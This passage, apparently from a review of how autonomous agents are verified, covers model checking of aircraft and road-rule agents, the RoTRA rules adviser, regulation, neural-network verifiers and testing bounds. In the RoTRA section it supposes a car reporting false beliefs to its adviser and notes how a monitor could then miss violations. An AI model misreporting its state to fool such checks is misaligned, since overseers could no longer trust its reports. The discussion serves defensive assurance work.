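With the sensor range fixed, there is only one possible run. Webster and colleagues admit that checking it looks a lot like testing, but reply that a model checker examines every step against a formal property and reports how any error arose. That is a fairly small advantage when there is only one run.

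AJPF then checked 1,001 sensor ranges, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held for all of them. The aircraft's closest approach was 944 feet with the shortest sensor range and 1,129 feet with the longest.

When the researchers ran the same encounter in the flight simulator, with the range at 20,000 feet, the minimum separation was 820 feet, 309 feet less than in the model. Part of the reason seemed to be that the aircraft in the model turned instantly, for example from a heading of 0° to 10.6°. In the simulator it turned at 0.83° per second, so that turn would take about 13 seconds. Adding this turn rate to the model reduced the separation to 929 feet, still 109 feet too high. The researchers suggest that the remaining difference may arise because the model ignores the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn. They checked the corrected model at all the sensor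 ranges, and the rule still held.

The model's error made the aircraft look safer than it was in the simulator. If the original model also overestimated separation by 309 feet at the shortest sensor range, the separation there would have been about 635 feet rather than 944. That still satisfies the rule, but by a much smaller margin. AJPF takes the environment as given, so it could not have revealed this error. The researchers found it by comparing the model with the simulator, but they had no real VEC123 to check the simulator against.

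The result covers only one kind of encounter. An intruder that comes from the side, flies faster or changes altitude would need another check. Webster and colleagues cite a proof by Platzer and Clarke that a particular roundabout manoeuvre avoids collisions between two aircraft in all cases. That proof covers far more situations, but it is about the manoeuvre itself. AJPF checks the program that decides when to carry out a manoeuvre.

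### Why a more realistic model can check less

A more realistic environment can make AJPF examine fewer of the agent's possible states. Suppose the sensor's one output is true or false, depending on whether an aircraft is approaching head-on. In the simple environment, AJPF tries both values, so it explores every reaction the Executive could have to the sensor.

In an environment with physics, the output becomes true only if the simulated aircraft meet head-on. If they never do, AJPF never reaches the plans that deal with an intruder, so it would miss any bug in them. The sweep of sensor ranges is similarly limited, because the Executive probably makes the same two decisions in each of the 1,001 runs, to avoid the intruder and then to resume its route, and only the timing differs.

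The simple environment therefore covers more of the agent's decisions, but it cannot support claims about distances in feet. The realistic environment can support such claims, but only for the encounters it includes. Webster and colleagues recommend using several environments with different amounts of detail. They also suggest varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, although each added variable slows the check.

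### The fuel belief that stayed

The most useful bug in the 2014 study concerned a property that appears nowhere in the Rules of the Air. Once the Executive has a belief about its fuel level, it should eventually delete it:

□(**B** fuel → ◇¬**B** fuel)

Here "fuel" stands for a single reading. If the Executive kept an old reading, its beliefs could include two different fuel levels at once, and it might approve a route that the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly.

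AJPF reported a violation after exploring 28 states in 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The researchers reran the check with more detailed output and found a leftover belief that the aircraft had 200 litres of fuel. The aircraft had landed at Sumburgh airport and was back at the ramp, so they first looked at the approach and landing plans, but those deleted their fuel reading correctly.

Further inspection of the code showed that the Executive received a fuel reading before taxiing out, before the approach and before taxiing in after landing. It deleted a reading at the last two points but not at the first. Adding one instruction to one plan fixed this.

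The repaired agent satisfied the property. Checking it took 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds, although AJPF explored only 365 new states. A model checker can stop as soon as it finds a violation, but it has to finish the search to show that there is none. Nearly two hours is a long time to check one property of a simulated prototype when a developer has to repeat the check after every change.

The simulated flights had missed the bug because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. Sending VEC123 towards Sumburgh with too little fuel to land might have revealed it. Webster and colleagues take this as evidence that model checking finds faults that simulation misses, and the example supports them. But AJPF found the fault only because someone had thought to write a property about deleting old beliefs. None of the 23 properties expresses the underlying safety requirement, that the aircraft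 must have enough fuel for the route it is about to fly.

### What aviation regulators accept

Webster and colleagues offer their results as evidence a manufacturer could submit to a regulator, but do not report that anyone has done so. They say that AJPF would first need tool qualification, a rigorous assessment of whether engineers can rely on a tool's output. Formal methods in general have made more progress toward acceptance in certification. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, gives them more attention than its predecessor did and has a supplement devoted to them.

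Nothing in these studies or the later work on certification indicates that a proof about a BDI agent has ever contributed to a real certification. In 2021, Costello and Xu reported in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* that no approved process existed for certifying an aircraft to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Academics had proposed several approaches, but most had not consulted certification officials, and none of the proposals had gone through the US Navy's flight-clearance authorities.

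Costello (a Navy commander) and Xu also object that most of this research deals with clear-cut rules, such as minimum distances between aircraft. The Navy qualifies a helicopter commander only when a commanding officer trusts that person's judgement in situations that do not go to plan. The objection applies to much of the Liverpool work, although the interviews about airmanship were an attempt to go beyond the written rules.

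Their own example is a large helicopter choosing where to land on unprepared ground. With the help of senior officers, they broke the pilot's task down into requirements covering factors such as the size and slope of the site, the wind, an escape route and engine power. They analysed the resulting specification with a theorem prover. The controller may choose any landing spot within set limits, but must switch to predetermined behaviour if it reaches a limit. Four senior officers agreed that the resulting protocol was an adequate model of a qualified commander, provided its assumptions were valid. Their agreement is useful support for the specification, but is far from enough to get permission to fly.

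Aviation's reliability requirement is another difficulty. Fisher, Collins and colleagues note in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that the probability of a catastrophic failure must typically be below one in a billion per flight hour. An AJPF proof cannot show that an aircraft meets this limit without failure rates for the sensors, the Planner and everything else the proof assumes to be correct.

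Regulators have recently concentrated on machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, as they would for conventional software. EASA (2026) therefore looks for other evidence that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which its developers intend it. The evidence includes:

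- how developers selected and labelled the data, and whether the data represents those conditions;
- how well the model performs on situations outside its training data, and how robust it is;
- test results for normal, abnormal and extreme conditions;
- a realistic role for the people who oversee the system;
- monitoring for faults and changes in performance after the system enters service.

Most of this evidence comes from measurement and from control of the development process, rather than from an exhaustive check of the system's decisions.

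These expectations are not yet settled rules. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover only supervised and unsupervised machine learning, in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA left reinforcement learning, generative AI and knowledge-based systems for later. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

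EASA's technical guidance has a broader scope than these proposed rules. The draft that EASA (2026) released in June 2026 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

Industry standards are also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working since 2019 on guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. Its members presented the draft at a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting in August 2025, when they aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. EUROCAE's schedule for the working group sets a June 2027 target for a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement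 learning.

It is unclear how EASA would classify an agent like the Executive. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the June draft, reports that EASA distinguishes knowledge-based AI, which draws its own inferences from a store of knowledge, from traditional programs, whose rules are all hand-written and traceable. The Executive's plans are hand-written and traceable, but an interpreter chooses among them based on the agent's current beliefs. If EASA treated the Executive as a traditional program, a manufacturer could try to use the existing provisions for formal methods once AJPF had passed tool qualification.

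If EASA treated the Executive as AI, its level would depend on whether the remote pilot could take over. EASA places systems that make automatic decisions under human oversight at Level 2, and those that operate with little or no human intervention at Level 3. An Executive whose pilot can always take over fits Level 2. If the radio link fails, the same program operates without the pilot and fits Level 3, which the rules proposed in 2025 do not cover.

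## Checking a driverless car's decisions against the rules of the road

The Highway Code is the nearest equivalent of the Rules of the Air for road users in Britain, and it has 307 numbered rules. Those that use "must" have legal backing, while those that use "should" are advice. A designer can write some of these rules into the agent that makes a driverless car's decisions, and then model check the agent. The designer can instead keep the rules in a separate program that sends the car the ones that apply, which works with any kind of driving software. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who helped develop AJPF, have worked on both designs.

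### Three junction rules inside the agent

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, took the first three of the Code's fourteen rules about junctions:

- Rule 170: watch out for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and do not enter until there is a safe gap.
- Rule 171: where a junction has a stop sign and a solid white line, stop before the line, then wait for a safe gap.
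- Rule 172: where the line across the road is broken, let traffic on the main road go first.

They wrote each rule in temporal logic and used the formulas to guide two models of the same behaviour. One is a set of timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks, so they can represent how long a car has waited. The other is a Gwendolen agent. They checked the automata with a model checker called UPPAAL and the agent with AJPF.

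The agent approaches the junction, reads the sign and looks for road users. If it sees one in the way, it waits and looks again. Once the junction is clear, it checks for a safe gap and enters when it finds one. The environment randomly sets which sign is present, whether a road user is in the way and whether there is a gap.

All 30 properties held, 18 in UPPAAL and 12 in AJPF. These four are typical:

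| Checker | Property |
|---|---|
| UPPAAL | While a road user is crossing, the car has not entered the junction |
| UPPAAL | When the car enters, its clock reads at least 2 |
| AJPF | □(**A** enter → ¬**B** road_user) |
| AJPF | □(**A** wait → (**B** road_user ∧ **B** busy_junction)) |

The first and third look alike, but the first is about the road user's location in the model and the third is about what the agent believes.

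UPPAAL took at most a hundredth of a second, and AJPF took 6 to 10 seconds per property, exploring 703 states each time. These checks were much faster than those on the aircraft, mainly because the problem is so small. The junction is a grid of nine squares with one car. The AJPF results all come from a single arrangement of three road users, only one of them on a square the car might enter. The agent decides only when to enter, and Alves and colleagues leave out speed, steering and collision avoidance.

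The results also don't fully cover the three rules, even with 30 properties. Rule 171 legally requires a driver to stop behind the line. In the published plans, the agent adds the belief that it has stopped as soon as it perceives a stop sign, without requesting a stop. This is harmless in the simulation, where the agent stays on its square until it acts, but none of the properties would detect a real car rolling across the line.

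Two of the AJPF properties probably establish nothing. They are meant to show that once the agent believes it has stopped at the sign, it always has the goal of entering the junction under the right pair of rules. As printed, neither formula has an "always" covering all of it, so both apply only to the start of the run. The agent has not stopped yet, so the "if" part is false and the properties hold whatever the agent does later.

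Alves and colleagues set the time limits in the UPPAAL model themselves, since the Code gives none. They conclude that the checks showed these limits to be reasonable, and that the limits could become recommendations for a digital version of the Code. But the checks show only that the model stays within the limits its designers built into it, so a badly chosen limit could pass too.

Neither checker examined the temporal-logic versions of the rules. Read literally, the formula for rule 172 requires the car to be entering a junction at every moment. The slip does not affect the results, but it shows that a person still has to judge whether the checked properties add up to the rule. Nor does anything prove that the Gwendolen agent behaves like the timed automata, because the two checks are independent. (An earlier study of vehicle platooning did combine results from the same two tools.)

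Alves and colleagues expect the other eleven junction rules to be similar and to need mainly new inputs, such as the colour of a traffic light. They may be right, but the results would still apply only to cars that use this agent.

### An adviser that any car can consult

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, moved the rules out of the car's decision-maker and into a separate program, RoTRA (Rules of The Road Advisor), written in Prolog, a language for stating facts and logical rules. They did this partly so that a manufacturer could show that its car follows the rules without revealing its source code.

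The car describes its situation *s* to RoTRA in three parts: a context, which is either "standard" or "emergency", a set of beliefs, and a set of intentions. Each rule *r* has the same three parts and a list of actions. The rule is applicable exactly when

beliefs(*r*) ⊆ beliefs(*s*), intentions(*r*) ⊆ intentions(*s*) and context(*r*) = context(*s*)

A rule applies only if the car has every belief and intention that the rule mentions and the contexts match. RoTRA returns the actions from all the applicable rules, each labelled "must" or "should".

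Rule 226 shows how this works. It requires headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, which generally means below 100 metres. It says that drivers may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves. Collenette and colleagues split it into two Prolog rules:

| Name | Context | Beliefs | Intentions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r226a | standard | visibility seriously reduced | none | *must* have headlights on; *should* have fog lights on |
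| r226b | standard | visibility clear | none | *must* have fog lights off |

Suppose a car has driven out of a foggy area with its fog lights still on. Rule r226b applies because the car's context is standard, its beliefs now include "visibility clear", and the rule lists no intentions to match. Rule r226a does not apply because the car no longer believes that visibility is seriously reduced. RoTRA returns the instruction that the car must turn its fog lights off, along with three general duties: to be considerate, to drive with care and attention, and not to drive dangerously. The car then decides what to do.

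Even this short example changes the Code's meaning. The Code permits fog lights in poor visibility, but r226a recommends them, so a car that followed all of RoTRA's advice would switch them on every time. Neither rule would give any advice to a car that believed visibility was neither clear nor seriously reduced.

Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Code by hand and wrote 313 Prolog rules. They left out rules that do not concern driverless cars, such as one for people using powered wheelchairs and one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, but they split other rules into several parts, so the two totals ended up close. They kept duplicates, such as rule 236, which repeats the requirement to switch off fog lights, so that anyone can compare the program with the Code. In an example with a red light, RoTRA answered in about a millisecond on a desktop computer.

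Collenette and colleagues then tested simple simulated cars on traffic lights, overtaking and right turns. A "reactive" car followed all the advice. A "morally bankrupt" car followed only the actions labelled "must" and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. Both obeyed the lights, but the morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and made its right turn in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers describe its driving as strictly legal but say it would fail a driving test. Its legality is doubtful, because the "must" actions include being careful and considerate, and the car had no way to turn such general duties into behaviour.

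### What RoTRA takes on trust

RoTRA relies on the car to report the beliefs it acts on. Collenette and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars behaved differently in a test environment. A car could similarly report one set of beliefs to RoTRA and act on another. Accurately reported beliefs may also be wrong, and if the car fails to detect a red light, RoTRA will not tell it to stop for the light.

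The car and RoTRA also need a shared vocabulary for road situations and actions. A BDI agent already stores its beliefs and intentions as separate entries, so it could send them to RoTRA with little extra work. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such entries. Its manufacturer would have to build another component to produce them, then show that the reported intentions match what the network is about to do. RoTRA makes no assumptions about a car's internal design, but for a learned driver this translation could be the hardest part of using it.

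RoTRA only gives advice, so someone must check separately that the car follows it. If a BDI agent is in charge, Collenette and colleagues suggest using AJPF to prove that it never ignores a "must", though they did not do this themselves. For other cars, they suggest a runtime monitor that compares the car's behaviour with RoTRA's advice and records or reports any departure. This would work with a learned driver, but if the monitor relied on the car's own beliefs, it would miss any red light the car missed.

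RoTRA does not check whether its recommendations conflict. Collenette and colleagues note that the Code has an implicit order of priority, in which people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. They did not build this order into the program. Exceptions are also awkward to write because, under their definition of an applicable rule, an extra belief within one context can make more rules apply but can never stop a rule from applying. If a police officer waves a car through a red light, the belief about the officer does not cancel the instruction to stop. The red-light rule would need an added condition such as "no officer is directing traffic".

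When a "must" rule conflicts with a "should" rule, the car can obey the "must" rule. A conflict between two "must" rules is harder to resolve, but Collenette and colleagues think there are few enough "must" rules that checking them for consistency is practical.

### Distances, exceptions and conflicts

Other ways of formalising traffic rules handle some of what these two designs leave out. Temporal logic can express that a car looks before it enters a junction, but it treats "safe gap" as an undefined symbol. *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, an earlier paper by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, even used this symbol for any situation in which a driver should take extra care.

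Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, use a logic that describes stretches of road and the vehicles on them. For a car *E*, they define a safe gap as

sg(*E*) ≡ free ∧ ℓ ≥ size(*E*)

This means a free stretch of road whose length ℓ is at least the size of the car. A longer formula specifies that this stretch is on the junction ahead of *E*. Another describes a potential collision, where the path *E* plans to take overlaps with space that another vehicle occupies or plans to occupy. A program can evaluate these formulas on a map of the junction, but it could not evaluate a bare symbol that way.

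Whether a gap counts as safe depends on the value of size(*E*). If it is just the car's length, a gap could count as safe while a lorry is about to drive into it, and the car would have to rely on the collision check. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) say the value depends on factors such as the road surface, the weather and the brakes, but they do not specify it.

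They also turn rules 170 and 171 into timed automata that use the spatial formulas as guards. For example, a car may go on to check for a gap only if there is no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead. They plan to run the automata for several rules side by side in UPPAAL and search for conflicts, such as a red light that forbids a turn and a green arrow that allows it. The paper reports no results from this search. Finding a conflict would not settle which rule should take precedence, which they expect to depend on the situation.

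Albert Rizaldi and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to formalise three German overtaking rules. Alves and colleagues report that Rizaldi's team proved five theorems about safe distance and used code generated from the formal rules to monitor a vehicle. Like the proof about the aircraft roundabout manoeuvre, these theorems cover many situations at once, but they do not show that a particular car's decision-making program follows the rules.

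Researchers often handle exceptions by ranking the rules. Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues represented a Queensland overtaking rule in a logic that lets one rule override another, and compared its verdicts with those of experts in 24 driving-simulator experiments. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes "rulebooks", which rank rules by importance so that a car can, for example, cross a line to avoid an obstacle. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American traffic rules into four priority levels by how binding they are. A ranking determines which rule the car follows when rules conflict, but someone has to justify the order.

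Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, handle exceptions after the event. They wrote the Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog, and tested them in a simulation of three roads and two junctions. Simulated monitors act like roadside cameras. If a vehicle is moving at a red light, a monitor records a potential violation. Another component, the validator, then asks whether the rules gave that vehicle permission to enter:

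- If they did, as with an ambulance, the violation is "mitigated".
- If they did not, as with an ordinary car, it is "punishable".

The monitor needs only what is visible from outside, such as the vehicle's speed and the colour of the light, so it can record a violation even if the car failed to detect the light. This makes it a useful complement to RoTRA. However, the simulation is simple, and Sartor and colleagues assume that the vehicles' sensor readings are correct.

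A car may also satisfy each rule on its own but fail when several apply at once. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing for this by turning rules into questions about a recorded simulation. For a left turn, the questions include whether the car indicated beforehand, whether it stayed behind a cyclist as it approached, and whether a pedestrian was in the road ahead when it crossed the line into the side road. The paper suggests using proofs to choose the tests, for example by looking for situations at the edge of a proof's assumptions.

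### Learned drivers and machine-written rules

A recording of a drive can be checked against the rules of the road however the car made its decisions, so this method suits a learned driver as well as a BDI agent. An engineer could run a trained network through thousands of simulated junctions and count how often it broke each rule. The count would be weak evidence of how the network behaves in situations missing from the simulation, but the engineer would not need a record of the network's beliefs to produce it.

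There is little evidence yet about how well these tools work with learned drivers. Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA with simple programmed cars. Sartor and colleagues used no machine learning and leave open how to combine it with their rules. In their review of earlier work, Collenette and colleagues also mention training a driver to comply with the rules, but a manufacturer that relied on training would still need a way to measure how well the driver complies.

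Machine learning has made more direct progress on writing the rules. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-4.1 to translate 20 traffic rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into Prolog. Under the best method, the model had to identify who must do what, describe the road scene in full, map it to logic and then write the code. It translated 15 rules correctly this way. Giving the model 19 worked examples instead produced 12 correct translations from ordinary English and 11 from a more structured form of English.

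The description of the scene matters because legal rules omit so much. A rule against overtaking in the oncoming lane, for example, is written for readers who already know that a solid white line can separate two directions of traffic. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and may do better, but an error rate of one in four is far too high for rules that a car will follow or a monitor will enforce, so a person would have to review every translation. That could still be quicker than writing hundreds of rules by hand, as Collenette and colleagues did.

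### What British law asks a manufacturer to show

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and is capable of doing so "safely and legally" (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Act treats travel as legal if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so a manufacturer does not have to show that its car will never break a rule.

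The government must also publish a statement of safety principles to guide these decisions. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. The government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups the expected behaviour into five themes:

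- vehicle control;
- anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards;
- obeying traffic rules;
- interacting with other road users;
- adapting to road conditions.

These principles are not yet final. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. In a summary of correspondence with a parliamentary committee, Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the principles will also guide an annual evaluation of each fleet's performance and the full regulatory framework should be ready by late 2027.

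The standard concerns how a vehicle drives, so it can apply to both a BDI agent and a neural network. This fits a view in the Law Commission's 2019 summary of responses to its consultation on automated vehicles that it was neither desirable nor realistic to ask developers to prescribe a vehicle's behaviour for every scenario in advance. The earlier paper by Alves and colleagues quotes the summary on this point.

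A proof like the one for the junction agent could support a claim about obeying traffic rules, since an agent that enters the junction only when it believes nobody is in the way will not knowingly break that part of rule 170. But the test in the Act concerns the risk of an infraction, which such a proof does not estimate. Road trials and simulations can estimate that risk for either kind of car.

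Following only the specific rules labelled "must" would not be enough either. The morally bankrupt car obeyed every traffic light but turned across oncoming traffic, which a careful and competent driver would not have done.

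## The case for assuring learned agents by measurement and network verification

An engineer can try to find out whether a car breaks the law rarely enough by counting its violations. Some engineers and AI developers would assure every learned agent in this way, by gathering evidence about the system that makes the choices. They would test it, prove facts about its network where they can, and monitor it in use.

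A learned agent can cope with situations its developers never thought of. The satellite's agent, by contrast, had no suitable response to some sequences of faults until its programmers added plans for them. A passenger might tell an airline's language-model agent that a strike has stopped the train to the airport and the only later flight has no room for a cello. Nobody is likely to have written a plan for this, but a language model can often find a reasonable answer.

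A proof also adds little assurance if the verified component has little influence on what the system does. The proofs about VEC123 assume that its Planner chooses routes that avoid other aircraft. The Gwendolen agent in the nuclear store decides only when to stop, while unverified software does all the driving. Someone still has to assess the Planner and the driving software, and most of the confidence in each system depends on that assessment. This objection is convincing where the hand-written part only passes tasks to learned parts, but weaker where it can block a dangerous action.

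### How a network verifier works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. To verify a network, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. A typical verifier then works like this:

1. It calculates the range of values that each neuron in the first layer can take, uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues to the output.
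2. If every value in the output range meets the condition, the verifier has proved the property.
3. If not, the range may just be too wide, so the verifier looks for an actual input that breaks the condition.
4. If it finds none, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a neuron's total is positive or negative, and repeats the process for each case.

Suppose a network computes how hard a car should steer back towards the centre of its lane. Its input *x* is the car's offset, between −1 and 1 metre. It has two neurons, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and outputs *y* = *a* + *b*. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

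| Range of *x* | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Bound on *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | undecided |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | proved |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | proved |

The first attempt fails because it treats *a* and *b* as independent, although they can never both be positive. Splitting at *x* = 0 fixes this. If the limit were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the verifier would find a counterexample such as *x* = 1, where *y* = 1.

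As with model checking, the difficulty is the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons of this kind could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of positive and negative totals. Verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations separately, partly because many neurons' totals keep the same sign over the whole input set. The best tools also bound each neuron with straight-line functions of the inputs rather than plain ranges, which preserves some of the relationship between neurons like *a* and *b*.

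### From ACAS Xu to current verifiers

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally relied on a very large table of scores, and researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in far less memory. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, an early verifier.

Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It produces five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score. Under one property, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and flying towards this one at high speed.

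A proof of the ACAS Xu property covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the region. It applies to the network that chooses the turn, whereas the proof about VEC123's Executive left that choice to the Planner. But the property does not determine which way the aircraft turns, and encounters at other distances need their own properties. The proof also assumes that the five input numbers are correct.

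An annual competition shows how much verification tools have improved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property.

The competition has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

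The properties vary widely, and so do the sizes of the networks:

| Kind of property | Example from the 2026 competition | Parameters in the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes do not alter the answer | An image keeps its label when pixels change slightly | up to 138 million |
| A condition holds throughout a region of states | A controlled system that starts in its safe region stays there | 1,000 to 4,000 |
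| The output moves in the right direction | An estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life responds correctly to changed readings | 60,000 to 262,000 |
| Outputs respect physical limits | Predicted settings for a power grid stay close to the limits on generators and voltage | 4,000 to 680,000 |
| Rewording does not alter the answer | A classifier still recognises a question about whether a chatbot is human | 4,000 |

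The network with 138 million parameters is VGGNet-16, an image classifier. Its verification problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind language models, but only ones that work with images. Two are image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters, deliberately designed to be shallow and narrow. Others belong to a set of image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Hai Duong and colleagues, who work on the verifier NeuralSAT, are developing a method aimed at large GPT models.

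Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that classifies 83.5% of small pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes four times as large classifies only 57% of pictures correctly, and a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct under those changes for 35%.

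Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the computer running the network rounds its numbers. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

### "Near this input" and "whenever the agent believes"

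Most properties of image networks concern the neighbourhood of one picture. If *f* is the network, *x* is the picture and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel, the property is

for every *x*′ with |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ ε, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

Suppose *x* is a photograph of a pallet in the warehouse and the network labels it "obstacle". A proof shows that slightly brighter, darker or noisier versions of this photograph get the same label. A photograph of the same pallet taken one step to the left is far outside the neighbourhood the proof covers. One set of problems in the competition concerns cameras on indoor robots, and the camera movements it covers are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

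The BDI property "whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop" applies to every pallet, person and wall that produces the belief, whereas the network proof covers only images close to one photograph. Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain an obstacle, so a verifier cannot check it. The BDI proof covers only what the agent does once it holds the belief, so even together the two proofs do not establish that the robot will recognise a pallet it has not seen before.

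ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. Researchers have tried to get the same advantage for camera-based controllers by adding a second network that generates images. In one competition problem, this network takes an aircraft's position on a taxiway, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces the camera image that the controller uses to steer. An engineer can then try to prove how the controller behaves for every position within a range. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so whether it applies to real camera images depends on how closely the two match, much as the 500-foot result depended on the simulated turn.

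Neither kind of proof covers what a language model might do over a long task. A message of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences. Each tool call also adds new text to the model's input, and that text depends on software and people outside the model. A rule such as "Never cancel a booking without the customer's consent" is also hard to express as a limit on the network's numerical outputs. AJPF does not apply either, because a language model has no plan library to check. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for a whole task.

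A verified network can still do a small job alongside a language model. For example, the classifier that recognises when someone asks whether a chatbot is human could screen messages before they reach a larger model. For each sentence, the researchers generate rewordings with the same meaning and turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier then checks every point in the smallest box that contains them. The box covers more than the generated rewordings, but a customer's wording may still fall outside it.

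### Counting failures

Testing avoids the problem of describing every input, because the tester only has to sample inputs and recognise a failure. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and a tester runs *n* independent cases drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

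If the tester sees no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. An agent with a higher rate would get through all *n* trials without failing less than one time in twenty. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. To show that an agent fails less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If the tester sees one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

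Trials of the complete robot in a real warehouse cover much that a proof about a BDI agent leaves out, such as the effects of glass doors, worn brakes and dirty lenses. The tester needs no access to the agent's plans or weights, so the same method works for a BDI agent, a neural network or a language model. It also gives a probability, as the British test for self-driving vehicles requires.

The amount of testing required rises quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour, and demonstrating it would take about three billion failure-free flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years. Simulation is faster, but the resulting bound applies only to failures in the simulator.

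### When the inputs or the agent change

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the trials. If the distribution changes but no case becomes more than *w* times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can be at most *w* times as high, and the bound becomes 3*w*/*n*. For example, after three million trials of an airline's agent without a failure, the bound is one failure in a million. If a winter storm makes some requests up to ten times as common, the bound rises to ten in a million.

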